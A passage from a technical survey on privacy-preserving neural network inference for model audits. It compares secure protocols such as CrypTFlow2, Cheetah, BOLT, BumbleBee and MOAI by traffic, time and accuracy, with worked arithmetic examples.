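3. The auditor receives the message for its actual block. Each party now holds one share of each answer, and neither knows the answers.

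The parties then use AND gates to combine neighbouring blocks in pairs until one answer remains. Comparing 32-bit numbers takes five rounds of messages. The parties use two more oblivious transfers, one in each direction, to multiply the hidden sign bit by the hidden number, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

A 32-bit ReLU takes 3,298 bits of communication this way, compared with 32,256 for a garbled circuit. It needs seven rounds rather than a garbled circuit's two, but all the ReLUs in a layer share the same rounds, and each layer of these networks has between about 8,000 and a million ReLUs. Over a transatlantic connection, Rathee and colleagues computed all the ReLUs of ResNet50 in 69 seconds, compared with 1,285 seconds for garbled circuits.

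Seven-bit blocks minimise traffic, but each transfer then offers 128 messages, which takes more computation. Four-bit blocks were faster in practice because they need about a third of the computation and only 30% more traffic.

The same comparison can find the largest of the thousand class scores. The protocol can then output only the winning class, which gives the auditor less information about the model than the full list of scores would.

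### Exact and approximate truncation

After every linear layer, the parties have to cut the fixed-point products back to the original number of binary places. To avoid communicating, each party can truncate its own share, but this can go wrong in two ways.

Suppose the parties work modulo 100, with 50 to 99 again standing for negative numbers, and want to drop the last digit of 37 to get 3.

- If the shares are 18 and 19, truncating them gives 1 + 1 = 2. The result is off by one because the parties lost the carry from 8 + 9.
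- If the shares are 81 and 56, they stand for −19 and −44. Rounding down gives −2 and −5, which add up to −7. The result is off by 10 because the shares wrapped around the modulus.

The probability of the large error is roughly the size of the hidden number divided by the modulus. For a product of about $2^{24}$, that is one in 256 with 32-bit arithmetic and about one in a trillion with 64-bit arithmetic. The 32-bit error rate is far too high for a network with millions of truncations, so CrypTFlow2's predecessor, CrypTFlow, used 64-bit numbers. According to Rathee and colleagues, Delphi also truncates locally and can make both kinds of error.

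CrypTFlow2 computes the two corrections instead. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the shares of an $\ell$-bit number $a$, and the parties want to drop $s$ bits, then modulo $2^\ell$

$$\left\lfloor \frac{a}{2^s} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{a_0}{2^s} \right\rfloor + \left\lfloor \frac{a_1}{2^s} \right\rfloor + c \cdot 2^{\ell - s} + d,$$

where the divisions treat the numbers as signed. The carry $d$ is 1 if the dropped parts of the shares add up to at least $2^s$, and 0 otherwise. The wraparound correction $c$ is 1 if both shares are negative but $a$ is not, −1 if $a$ is negative but neither share is, and 0 otherwise. In the example with −19 and −44, $c$ is 1 and adds 100/10 = 10, which turns −7 into 3.

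The parties can find both corrections with the comparison protocol. For 32-bit numbers and 12 dropped bits, this takes 4,310 bits of communication, compared with 24,064 for a garbled circuit. CrypTFlow2 also postpones the truncation until after the ReLU where possible. Numbers are never negative after a ReLU, so the parties can skip one of the comparisons.

The result matches an unencrypted fixed-point run of the network bit for bit. Since there are no random errors to avoid, the numbers can also be shorter. Rathee and colleagues found that 32 bits were enough for two of their three ImageNet networks, but ResNet50 needed 37 to keep its reported accuracy.

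### Linear layers without rotations

CrypTFlow2 offers two methods for the linear layers. One uses oblivious transfer, which needs little computation but a lot of traffic. The other uses Gazelle's homomorphic encryption with fewer rotations. Better code made a large difference here too. The first layer of ResNet50 took 306 seconds with Delphi's implementation and 18 seconds with CrypTFlow2's.

Huang, Lu, Hong and Ding published Cheetah in 2022. It does the encrypted linear layers without any rotations.

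Homomorphic schemes of this type encrypt polynomials. Gazelle uses an extra encoding to divide each ciphertext into slots. Polynomial multiplication then acts on each slot separately, so the owner has to rotate the slots to add them up. Cheetah puts the numbers directly into the polynomial's coefficients, because ordinary polynomial multiplication already adds up products.

Take the input (3, 5) and the weights (2, −1), whose dot product is 6 − 5 = 1. The auditor encrypts $3 + 5X$. The owner writes its weights in reverse order, as $-1 + 2X$, and multiplies:

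$$(3 + 5X)(-1 + 2X) = -3 + X + 10X^2.$$

The coefficient of $X$ is the dot product, 1. A second row of weights, (1, 4), fits into the same multiplication if the owner reverses it and moves it up by two powers of $X$:

$$(3 + 5X)(-1 + 2X + 4X^2 + X^3) = -3 + X + 22X^2 + 23X^3 + 5X^4.$$

The coefficients of $X$ and $X^3$ are 1 and 23, the two outputs that Gazelle's diagonal method needed a rotation to compute. The other coefficients are by-products that also depend on the weights, so the owner extracts only the two outputs before replying. It also subtracts a random mask from each, as in Gazelle. Convolutions work in much the same way. Layers too large for one polynomial have to be split into blocks.

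Another benefit of coefficients is that they work modulo a power of two, whereas slots need a suitable prime modulus. Comparisons need less communication modulo a power of two. In CrypTFlow2, a 32-bit ReLU takes 3,298 bits of traffic modulo a power of two and 5,288 with a general modulus.

Cheetah also uses a newer form of oblivious transfer, in which the parties exchange short random seeds and expand them locally into millions of random transfers. Each transfer in CrypTFlow2 requires at least 128 bits of traffic, so this saves most of the communication in the nonlinear layers. When truncating, Cheetah corrects the large wraparound error but leaves out the carry $d$, so the result can be off by one in the last binary place. This rarely affects a prediction.

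### Time and traffic for one image

Rathee and colleagues used machines with four processor cores and 16 GB of memory. Their local connection carried 377 MB per second with a round-trip delay of 0.3 milliseconds, and their transatlantic connection carried 40 MB per second with a round-trip delay of 80 milliseconds. Cheetah's figures come from its own paper, whose tests used a different wide-area connection.

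| Network and system | Connection | Offline (s) | Online (s) | Total (s) | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32, Delphi | local | 61.8 | 7.0 | 68.8 | 5.6 GiB |
| ResNet32, Delphi with CrypTFlow2's nonlinear layers | local | 17.7 | 0.6 | 18.3 | 0.7 GiB |
| ResNet50, CrypTFlow2 with oblivious transfer | local | – | – | 619 | 371 GiB |
| ResNet50, CrypTFlow2 with oblivious transfer | wide-area | – | – | 3,612 | 371 GiB |
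| ResNet50, CrypTFlow2 with homomorphic encryption | local | – | – | 546 | 32 GiB |
| ResNet50, CrypTFlow2 with homomorphic encryption | wide-area | – | – | 936 | 32 GiB |
| ResNet50, Cheetah | wide-area | – | – | under 150 | 2.3 GB |

Each ResNet32 total is the sum of the published times for linear and nonlinear layers, and each offline time is the total minus the online time. The ResNet50 times are for the whole run.

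The 20- to 30-fold speedup claimed in CrypTFlow2's abstract, over the previous best system on the older benchmarks, applies only to the nonlinear layers. With Delphi's linear layers included, the total time for ResNet32 falls from 69 seconds to 18, which is about four times faster. CrypTFlow2's faster convolution code might reduce that further, but Rathee and colleagues don't report a total with it for this network.

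Huang and colleagues report that CrypTFlow2 took 5.6 times as long as Cheetah to run ResNet50 over the same connection and sent 12.9 times as much data. For an audit between two organisations, the reduction in traffic probably matters more, because both can add machines more easily than bandwidth.

*High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) cites two newer two-party systems, Panther and SecONNds, both from 2025. SecONNds does its comparisons with bit triples that the parties prepare offline, and one variant gives exactly the same results as an unencrypted run. The 2026 paper's own protocols use packed secret sharing, which puts several values into one share but needs more than two parties.

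### Choosing for a one-off audit

Since nobody in a one-off audit is waiting for an individual answer, the parties should compare systems by total time and total traffic.

By that measure Delphi is a poor choice. It makes sense only if the answers must come soon after the auditor reveals or writes the items, for example when each question depends on the previous answer. The auditor then has to store the garbled circuits until they are used, which would take up to about 5.5 TiB for 1,000 items on ResNet32. Any update to the model's weights also makes the linear part of the preparation useless.

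For most image classifiers, Cheetah is the best of the three. Auditing ResNet50 on 1,000 images with Cheetah would require about 2.3 TB of traffic, which would take about two days on a 100 Mbps connection. CrypTFlow2 with homomorphic encryption would require about 35 TB, which would take about 32 days.

CrypTFlow2 still suits a small audit whose result someone may dispute, because its exact arithmetic rules out one source of error. A later trial on chest X-rays used it. If both parties can rent machines in the same data centre, its oblivious-transfer version is also worth testing. On a local connection, that version was at least 20% faster than the homomorphic-encryption version for two of the three ImageNet networks, SqueezeNet and DenseNet121. For ResNet50, the homomorphic-encryption version was faster on both connections tested, because oblivious-transfer traffic grows with the square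 of the length of the numbers used, and ResNet50 needs longer numbers.

CrypTFlow2's homomorphic version hides the same layer details from the auditor as Gazelle does, but its oblivious-transfer version doesn't. In both versions, the auditor learns the bit length of the numbers and the position of the binary point, which depend slightly on the weights.

The parties can choose between CrypTFlow2 and Cheetah by timing both on a few public images. Cheetah's published code keeps CrypTFlow2's interface, so they can convert a model written in TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, and run it on both.

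### Checking the arithmetic on public items

Before the audit, the parties should use public images to check that the secure version behaves like the original model. The owner runs each image through the original model and an unencrypted fixed-point copy, and the two parties run it through the secure protocol with the settings they will use in the audit. Comparing the three sets of results helps locate any errors.

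If the fixed-point copy differs from the original, the cause is rounding or overflow. Rounding changes all the scores slightly, so it changes the predicted class only when two classes are nearly tied. Using more binary places reduces these differences.

With overflow, by contrast, most images give almost perfect results and a few give absurd ones. For example, in arithmetic modulo 100, 30 + 30 gives 60, which stands for −40. ReLU turns that into 0, so the network loses a strong signal completely. The owner can confirm an overflow by repeating the run with longer numbers and the same number of binary places. If the absurd results disappear, the original numbers were too short.

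If the secure run differs from the fixed-point copy, the protocol or its software caused the difference. With CrypTFlow2, any difference means a bug. Cheetah's scores may differ slightly because its truncation is approximate, so the parties need to agree on a tolerance. With purely local truncation, as in Delphi, a large error can also appear at random and disappear when the parties rerun the same image.

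A check that finds no disagreements gives only limited assurance. If the predicted class agrees on all 1,000 public images tested, the true disagreement rate on similar images is probably below 0.3%. If only 100 of those images concern a minority group, the upper limit for that group is about 3%, which could matter in a fairness audit.

CrypTFlow2's compiler chooses how many bits each number has, and how many of those are fractional, by testing different settings on a validation set. An auditor's deliberately unusual test items may produce larger intermediate values than any image in that set. If those values overflow, the resulting error would look like a failure of the model. The owner can guard against this by recording the largest intermediate value on the public images and leaving a few spare bits above it. Each spare bit doubles the available range and adds only about 3% to the traffic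 for CrypTFlow2's ReLUs.

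## Language models: interactive two-party protocols

Modern language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a list of numbers. They then pass these lists through a stack of layers with the same structure but different weights. As with image classifiers, encryption suits the linear operations and secret sharing suits the nonlinear ones. Transformers are harder to handle, though, because they also multiply hidden values by other hidden values, and their nonlinear functions are much more complicated than ReLU.

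Most published measurements use BERT-base, an older model with 110 million parameters and 12 layers that classifies text but doesn't generate it. It represents each token by 768 numbers, so the input to each layer for a 128-token prompt is a 128 × 768 table.

Nearly all the protocols assume semi-honest parties. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) examined 62 systems, 55 of which make this assumption.

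### One layer, operation by operation

Before the first layer, the parties have to look up each of the auditor's tokens in the owner's table of starting values without revealing the token. The auditor can write the token as a row of zeros with a single 1, and the parties multiply this row by the table. *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such lookup in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens took 1.4 MB of communication and about half a second.

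Each layer then works as follows:

1. The parties multiply each token's numbers by three weight matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. The owner knows the weights, so Gazelle's masked linear step works here.
2. They compute a score for every pair of tokens, which is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key. Neither party knows the queries or the keys.
3. They apply softmax, which turns each token's scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.
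4. They use these numbers to take a weighted average of the values. This is another product of two hidden tables.
5. They multiply the result by a further weight matrix, add the layer's original input and normalise.
6. They multiply by weights that expand each token's 768 numbers to 3,072, apply a function called GELU to every number, and multiply by weights that shrink the list back to 768. Then they add and normalise again.

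If $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the tables of queries, keys and values, steps 2 to 4 compute

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{64}}\right)V.$$

BERT-base does this with 12 separate "heads" in each layer, each using 64 numbers per token.

The auditor and the owner must cooperate to multiply two hidden values, because each of the product's two cross terms combines a share from each party.

Softmax involves comparisons, exponentials and a division. For the scores 2 and 0, the parties find the larger score and subtract it from both, which leaves 0 and −2. The exponentials are 1 and 0.135, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.88 and 0.12.

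GELU is a smooth version of ReLU, defined as

$$\text{GELU}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x\left(1 + \text{erf}\left(\tfrac{x}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right),$$

where erf is a standard S-shaped function from statistics. GELU turns 1 into 0.84 and −1 into −0.16. The sign of the input is enough to compute ReLU, but GELU also requires the parties to evaluate a curve.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation and rescales the result with learned weights. Each party can compute its share of the mean on its own. Dividing by the standard deviation requires squares and a reciprocal square root, though only one root per token.

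In *BOLT* (2024), Pang, Zhu and colleagues measured the traffic of each operation in their own system and in Iron, a 2022 system they reimplemented because its code wasn't public. The figures are for one layer of BERT-base and a 128-token prompt. The last column is for a version of BOLT that discards half the tokens.

| Operation | Iron (MB) | BOLT (MB) | BOLT with pruning (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
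| Queries, keys, values and scores | 4,844 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Weighted average of values | 4,918 | 9.9 | 2.8 |
| Other multiplications by weights | 238 | 27.0 | 13.5 |
| Softmax | 3,596 | 1,448 | 451 |
| GELU | 7,960 | 1,472 | 777 |
| Layer normalisation | 871 | 599 | 291 |

In BOLT without pruning, the three nonlinear functions account for 99% of this traffic. Each GELU takes about 3.9 kB and each softmax score about 7.7 kB, compared with 0.4 kB for a ReLU in CrypTFlow2. A complete run transfers 281 GB with Iron, 59.6 GB with BOLT without pruning, and 25.7 GB with BOLT with pruning. These figures are higher than 12 times the column totals, probably because the parties also convert and rescale numbers between operations.

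### Long prompts and long answers

Most of the computation grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, because every token goes through the same multiplications, GELUs and normalisations. The number of attention scores grows with the square of the length, because each attention head computes a score for every pair of tokens. BERT-base has 12 heads per layer, so each layer computes 12 × 128 × 128 = 196,608 scores for 128 tokens and 12.6 million for 1,024 tokens.

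When BOLT's pruning halved the number of tokens, softmax traffic fell by a factor of 3.2 rather than 4, because some of the work, such as the division, happens once per token. If the trend continued, a prompt of 1,024 tokens would need 33 to 64 times as much softmax traffic as one of 128.

Generating text takes even more work. A language model produces one token at a time, each dependent on the previous ones, so the parties have to go through all the layers again for every token. An ordinary server avoids part of this work by storing the keys and values of earlier tokens in a "KV cache", so that a new token needs only one new row of attention scores per head. *CryptoGen* (2026) does the same with an encrypted cache, but the parties still have to compute every layer for the new token.

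Lu and colleagues needed about 8 minutes per token to run LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on ordinary processors. Das and colleagues list 832 seconds and 5.6 GB per token for the same system and model, perhaps from a different network setting. At these rates, a 100-token answer would take about 13 to 23 hours, and projected times for larger models are longer. Multiple-choice questions are far more suitable for an encrypted audit because each answer needs only one token.

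In CipherGPT (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the parties prepare the multiplications for many tokens together, since the model applies the same weights to every token. But Lu and colleagues point out that this reduces traffic only with about 10 million rows of input. At one row per token, that is about 78,000 prompts of 128 tokens, more than most audits contain.

### How BOLT packs a prompt

*Iron* (2022) was the first of these systems to run standard transformers between two parties. It builds on Cheetah's method of encoding numbers as polynomial coefficients, and packs whole matrices more tightly to use fewer ciphertexts. But it uses secret sharing to multiply hidden matrices, which is why the operations in those two rows of the table take almost 5 GB each.

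BOLT packs the prompt by column. Suppose a prompt has two tokens with two numbers each, (3, 5) and (7, 1). The first column is (3, 7) and the second is (5, 1), and BOLT puts both into one ciphertext as (3, 7, 5, 1). If a layer has two outputs with weights (2, −1) and (1, 4), the owner computes them like this:

- It multiplies (3, 7, 5, 1) by (2, 2, 4, 4) and gets (6, 14, 20, 4).
- It rotates the input by one whole column to (5, 1, 3, 7), multiplies by (−1, −1, 1, 1) and gets (−5, −1, 3, 7).
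- It adds the two and gets (1, 13, 23, 11).

The first output is 1 for the first token and 13 for the second, and the second output is 23 for the first token and 11 for the second. This is Gazelle's diagonal method with each weight repeated once per token. The tokens of one prompt act as a batch, much as separate images do in CryptoNets. The result has the same layout as the input and leaves no slots empty.

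Rotations still take most of the computing time, so BOLT splits them into small and large steps. For example, if the owner needs a table of values in all 16 possible positions, it would normally perform 15 rotations. It can instead use 6 by rotating the input by 1, 2 and 3 columns, multiplying by suitably shifted weights, adding the products in four groups, and rotating three of the sums by 4, 8 and 12 columns. To compute the queries for one head of BERT-base, Gazelle's method would need 96,768 rotations and 1,664 ciphertexts, while BOLT needs 43 rotations and 13 ciphertexts.

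To multiply two hidden tables, BOLT keeps both encrypted under the auditor's key, and the owner multiplies the ciphertexts directly. This adds much more noise than multiplying by known weights, so these steps need larger ciphertexts. The owner then masks the result and the auditor decrypts it, as in Gazelle. The step that includes the scores uses 7 MB of traffic, compared with 4.8 GB in Iron.

### Replacing curves with polynomials

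Iron computes GELU and softmax from lookup tables and general-purpose protocols. BOLT uses the fact that GELU is almost a straight line except near zero. It leaves inputs above 2.7 unchanged and replaces those below −2.7 with 0. In between, it uses

$$\text{GELU}(x) \approx \tfrac{x}{2} + g(|x|),$$

where $g$ is a polynomial of degree 4.

The parties evaluate all the pieces on their shares and use comparisons to select the right one, so neither learns which piece was selected. Since everyone knows the coefficients in advance, Pang and colleagues could rearrange the polynomial so that it needs only two multiplications of hidden numbers instead of three. The average error is about 0.001.

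For the exponentials in softmax, BOLT uses the fact that subtracting ln 2 ≈ 0.693 from an exponent halves the result. To compute $e^{-2}$, the parties write −2 as −2 × 0.693 − 0.614. They then need $e^{-0.614}$, halved twice. Between −0.693 and 0, a quadratic is accurate enough:

$$e^p \approx 0.3585(p + 1.353)^2 + 0.344.$$

This gives 0.540 for $p = -0.614$, and two halvings give 0.1350. The correct value is 0.1353.

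BOLT's pruning, which Pang and colleagues call word elimination, is a much larger change. The parties add up each token's attention scores, sort the hidden totals and discard the tokens below the median. *CipherPrune* (2025) criticises this method because it removes half the tokens whatever the input or task. An auditor should leave pruning off because the discarded tokens could include a word that the correct answer depends on, and the deployed model would have processed that word.

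Pang and colleagues report these times for one prompt of 128 tokens on BERT-base, using two machines with 64 virtual processors each:

| Bandwidth and round-trip delay | Iron (s) | BOLT (s) | BOLT with pruning (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Gbps, 0.8 ms | 475 | 185 | 91 |
| 200 Mbps, 40 ms | 6,453 | 1,563 | 913 |
| 200 Mbps, 80 ms | 6,845 | 1,949 | 1,419 |
| 100 Mbps, 40 ms | 12,759 | 2,855 | 1,343 |
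| 100 Mbps, 80 ms | 12,996 | 3,139 | 1,744 |

The headline speedup of 4.8 to 9.5 times over Iron includes pruning. Without it, BOLT is about 2.6 to 4.5 times faster.

A run takes more than 10,000 rounds of messages, so doubling the delay from 40 to 80 ms at 200 Mbps adds more than six minutes. An auditor with many items can spread that waiting time across them by running several at once. Sending 59.6 GB one way at 100 Mbps would take about 80 minutes, but BOLT finished in 48 minutes, which implies that the connection carried its full bandwidth in both directions at once.

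### BumbleBee

BumbleBee reduces the traffic for the same BERT-base prompt from 59.6 GB to 6.4 GB. Like Cheetah, it puts numbers into polynomial coefficients. After a multiplication, many coefficients are by-products that waste space in the ciphertexts the owner returns. BumbleBee removes them under encryption and interleaves the useful coefficients from several ciphertexts.

Suppose two encrypted results are $1 + 9X + 13X^2 + 4X^3$ and $23 + 6X + 11X^2 + 8X^3$, and only the constant and the coefficient of $X^2$ matter in each. A standard operation on ciphertexts flips the sign of every odd power, which turns the first polynomial into $1 - 9X + 13X^2 - 4X^3$. Adding this to the original and dividing by 2 leaves $1 + 13X^2$. The same steps reduce the second polynomial to $23 + 11X^2$, and multiplying by $X$ shifts it to $23X + 11X^3$. The sum is

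$$1 + 23X + 13X^2 + 11X^3,$$

so one ciphertext now holds all four useful numbers.

For a table of 128 × 768 numbers and a 768 × 768 weight matrix, interleaving reduces the traffic from 30 MB to 5 MB, and the multiplication takes half a second on a local network. An older compression method achieves the same reduction but takes 7 seconds. To multiply two hidden tables, the parties run this protocol twice, once for each cross term.

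BumbleBee splits GELU into four pieces, including a cubic from −5 to −1.97 and a polynomial of degree 6 from −1.97 to 3. The two polynomials nearly agree around −1.97, so choosing the wrong one there adds little error. The parties can therefore ignore the lowest bits when they compare a hidden number with the boundary. They also use squares where possible, because squaring a shared number takes half as much work as multiplying two different ones.

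The exponential uses the approximation

$$e^x \approx \left(1 + \frac{x}{64}\right)^{64},$$

which takes six squarings, and BumbleBee sets the result to zero below −14. For $x = -1$ it gives 0.365, while the correct value is 0.368.

Evaluating about a million GELUs takes 0.40 GB of communication and 4 seconds on a local network in BumbleBee, compared with 3.85 GB and 33 seconds in BOLT. Part of the saving comes from using the same compact oblivious transfer as Cheetah. BumbleBee also avoids a conversion step by doing all its arithmetic modulo a power of two. BOLT's encryption works modulo a prime, so its parties have to convert the results before they can compare them efficiently.

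Lu and colleagues report that BumbleBee is three times as fast as BOLT overall. Das and colleagues don't consider the two papers strictly comparable, because BOLT doesn't state whether its figures are averaged over several queries, and BumbleBee reports message rounds only for individual components. Still, BumbleBee sends much less data. An audit with 1,000 such prompts would take about six days on a 100 Mbps connection with BumbleBee and about two months with BOLT.

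### Fewer conversions

In most two-party systems, the owner does the encrypted multiplications. In AntTech's *Nimbus* (2024), the auditor does them for the linear layers. The auditor then has to hold the owner's weights in encrypted form, which some owners may refuse. Nimbus also approximates each nonlinear function with a simpler polynomial, fitted to the values that typically reach it. AntTech reports speedups of up to five times.

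*Breaking the Layer Barrier* (2025) presents BLB, a system designed to switch less often between encryption and secret sharing. BLB splits layers into small operations and merges neighbouring linear ones. For example, no nonlinear function separates the weighted average of the values from the next weight matrix, so the owner can do both multiplications before the parties return to secret sharing. Merged operations produce longer numbers, which BLB handles with CKKS, an encryption scheme for approximate arithmetic. BLB needs 21 times less communication than BOLT.

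*EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) restricts the encrypted data to three layouts, chosen so that each operation's output already has the layout the next one needs. CKKS slots hold complex numbers, so EncFormer puts one set of values in the real parts and another in the imaginary parts, which halves the number of ciphertexts needed when switching to secret sharing.

Zhu and colleagues report that EncFormer generates 30.4 times less traffic than BOLT, 2.6 times less than BumbleBee and 1.4 times less than BLB. Its average running time is lower by factors of 9.8, 2.1 and 1.3, respectively. The traffic comparison covers only the online phase, so an auditor would also need the offline figure before choosing EncFormer over BumbleBee. The tests used graphics processors and models no larger than BERT-large, so they don't show how EncFormer performs on a model the size of LLaMA-7B.

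### Whether the audit measures the deployed model

Every approximation makes the audited model slightly different from the one being sold. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues examined, 7 run the model exactly, 40 approximate it and 14 modify it. The breakdown doesn't account for the remaining system.

Das and colleagues call both BOLT and BumbleBee "approximate", but an auditor can't rely on that label alone. Pang and colleagues retrained their models for BOLT with the polynomials, rounding and pruning in place, which changed the weights, while Lu and colleagues used published weights for BumbleBee without retraining. Although BumbleBee's GELU approximation has a larger average error than BOLT's, BumbleBee is the better choice for an audit because the owner can enter the same weights it deploys.

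BOLT's accuracy figures are also weak evidence of how the same weights behave with and without encryption, because the ordinary model's scores come from earlier papers. Without pruning, BOLT scores 91.7% on SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell if a film review is positive, compared with 92.4% for the ordinary model. On STS-B, which measures how well a model judges the similarity of sentences, BOLT scores 88.0, compared with 89.6 for the ordinary model.

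BOLT loses about one point on SST-2, which Pang and colleagues attribute to how it converts secret shares back to ciphertexts. It skips an exact conversion, which leaves a small chance of a large error. They estimate that correcting this would add 3–7% to the running time, an increase an auditor should accept.

Lu and colleagues compare BERT-base's results with and without BumbleBee more directly. The model answers 70.04% of questions correctly either way on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. With BumbleBee, its accuracy falls from 90.3% to 90.2% on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, the correlation between its answers and the correct ones falls from 0.616 to 0.608.

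As with the squaring networks, a model can get the same score with and without encryption but give different answers. BERT-base gets 194 of RTE's 277 questions right, and it would still get 194 if encryption made 10 of those answers wrong and 10 of the wrong answers right.

An approximation fitted to typical inputs, as in Nimbus, may be much less accurate on the strange or hostile prompts that auditors like to use. MPCFormer, another system, uses cruder replacements for the functions and needs further training to recover accuracy. According to Pang and colleagues, it still loses more than 5% on small datasets.

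### Comparing answers item by item

The parties can measure the difference on public items before the audit, using the same three-way comparison as for image classifiers. For language models, the owner's unencrypted copy must reproduce the polynomials as well as the rounding. The public items should match the hidden ones in length, format and subject, and include some deliberately odd prompts.

The parties should agree on a tolerance before they see any results. Otherwise, the owner could blame the encryption for a bad score, or the auditor could dismiss a good one. They can base the tolerance on the share of items whose marks change under encryption, because the overall score can't shift by more than that share. If the marks change on 12 of 1,000 public items, the true rate on similar items is probably below about 2%, allowing for chance. With a pass mark of 80%, the parties could then agree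 to treat any score between 78% and 82% as undecided.

A fairness audit needs a wider margin. If each group's error rate can move by up to 2 percentage points, the gap between two groups could change by up to 4 points, because one rate could rise while the other falls. The parties should measure the disagreement separately for each group and include enough public items from the smallest group.

Generated text needs a different comparison, because one different word early in the secure version's answer may change the rest completely, even if the two versions are almost identical. The owner can give both versions the same fixed text and compare which token each would choose next at every position. Both versions have to pick the most likely token rather than sample at random. The owner should also run the deployed model twice on the same items, since its answers can vary slightly between machines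 even without encryption.

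## Language models: fully homomorphic encryption and outside helpers

Interactive protocols such as BOLT exchange thousands of messages and many gigabytes of data for one short prompt. There are two ways to avoid most of this communication. The owner can run the whole model under homomorphic encryption, as in CryptoNets, so that the auditor only sends ciphertexts and decrypts the answer, but this needs far more computation. Alternatively, a third party can supply random numbers in advance or take part in the computation. This is faster, but both sides must trust the third party.

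### How CKKS handles real numbers

The main homomorphic systems for language models use CKKS, the approximate scheme that BLB and EncFormer also use. CKKS treats the noise in a ciphertext as rounding error, so 0.375 might decrypt to 0.3750001, an error a neural network can usually tolerate.

CKKS uses fixed-point numbers, so 0.375 becomes 375 at a scale of 1,000. As in the other protocols, the owner has to divide by the scale after each multiplication. In CKKS, this division also removes one factor from the ciphertext's modulus. Each factor is called a level, and each successive multiplication uses one up.

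When no levels are left, the owner has to bootstrap the ciphertext, which restores its levels without decrypting it. The owner first reinterprets the ciphertext using a much larger modulus, which adds an unknown multiple of the old modulus to the hidden number. If the old modulus was 10,000, a hidden number of 375 might become 30,375. The owner then evaluates a polynomial that approximates the remainder after division by 10,000, which brings the number back to about 375.

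Bootstrapping also uses levels. With the settings in *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), it takes 15 levels and leaves 13 for the model. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) reports that each bootstrap took 0.37 seconds on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. The paper's system needs 1,072 bootstraps to generate one token with GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, and they take about 395 of the 544 seconds per token.

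### Nonlinear functions without comparisons

BOLT and BumbleBee split GELU into pieces and use a comparison to choose the right piece for each input. CKKS has no direct way to compare numbers, so a single polynomial has to fit the whole range of inputs. Kanpak and Unat use a degree-47 polynomial for GELU, while BOLT's has degree 4.

Division is harder still. A common method, Goldschmidt iteration, can be written as a product. For $x$ between 0 and 2, let $y = 1 - x$. Then

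$$\frac{1}{x} \approx (1 + y)(1 + y^2)(1 + y^4)\cdots$$

For $x = 0.6$, three factors give 1.4 × 1.16 × 1.0256 ≈ 1.666, and the correct value is 1.667. For $x = 0.01$, three factors give 7.7 instead of 100. Covering a wide range of inputs therefore takes many more factors, and each one uses up levels.

Softmax normally starts by finding the largest score, which requires comparisons. Recent systems instead shrink the scores, take their softmax, and undo the shrinking by squaring the outputs and dividing each square by their sum. If the scores are 2 and 0, the owner halves them to 1 and 0, whose softmax is 0.731 and 0.269. The squares are 0.534 and 0.072, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.88 and 0.12, the softmax of the original scores.

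All these approximations can fail badly outside the range they were built for. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that the softmax methods of two earlier systems, NEXUS and MOAI, diverge on the inputs that occur in large language models. The parties therefore need the comparison on public items here too.

Some designers change the model instead. *ENSI* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, which removes the multiplications by weights, and replaces softmax with a simpler function. An audit could use this method only if the owner deployed such a model.

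### NEXUS, THOR and MOAI

All three systems run BERT-base without interaction. *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) presents NEXUS as the first non-interactive protocol for transformers. The auditor sends one encrypted input and receives one encrypted result, with 164 MB of traffic in total, 372.5 times less than BOLT.

THOR arranges the numbers along diagonals to reduce rotations, but its calculations use more levels. MOAI packs by column, which removes the rotations from multiplications by known weights. For the same two tokens, (3, 5) and (7, 1), with weights 2 and −1, one ciphertext holds the first number of each token, (3, 7), and another holds the second, (5, 1). The owner doubles the first ciphertext and subtracts the second, which gives (1, 13), the same result as BOLT's method but without a rotation.

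This is CryptoNets' packing with tokens instead of images, and it has the same weakness. A prompt of 128 tokens fills only 128 of the 32,768 slots in a ciphertext of the size Cachemir uses. MOAI fills the remaining slots with tokens from other prompts, so a full batch contains 256 prompts. *MOAI* reports 2.36 minutes per prompt on one graphics processor, averaged over a batch. At that rate, a full batch would take about 10 hours, and no answer would be ready until the whole batch finished.

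That delay hardly matters in an audit with a fixed test set. An audit of 1,000 prompts would fill almost four batches and take about 40 hours. The owner could run the batches at the same time on separate machines without involving the auditor. THOR takes 10.43 minutes per prompt, so it would need about a week to run the same audit on one processor.

The true gap between MOAI and THOR is probably smaller. *MOAI* claims to take 52.8% less time than THOR, which implies that THOR took only about 5 minutes per prompt in that comparison, perhaps because the hardware was different.

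### Generating text under encryption

Packing helps much less when the model generates an answer, because it processes only one new token at a time. The 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, which leaves seven-eighths of the slots empty. Cachemir fills them with copies of the list and multiplies each copy by different weights. It also keeps an encrypted KV cache, as CryptoGen does. MOAI's batches could also fill the slots, but Yu, Soto and colleagues point out that this batching works poorly when prompts and answers differ in length.

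ROSETTA speeds up the nonlinear functions by combining CKKS with TFHE, a scheme that encrypts one number at a time and can look up a value in a table during bootstrapping. Suppose the table is (6, 7, 3, 5) and the encrypted position is 2, counting from 0. The owner rotates the table left by the encrypted position, which gives (3, 5, 6, 7), and takes the first entry, all without learning the position or the answer.

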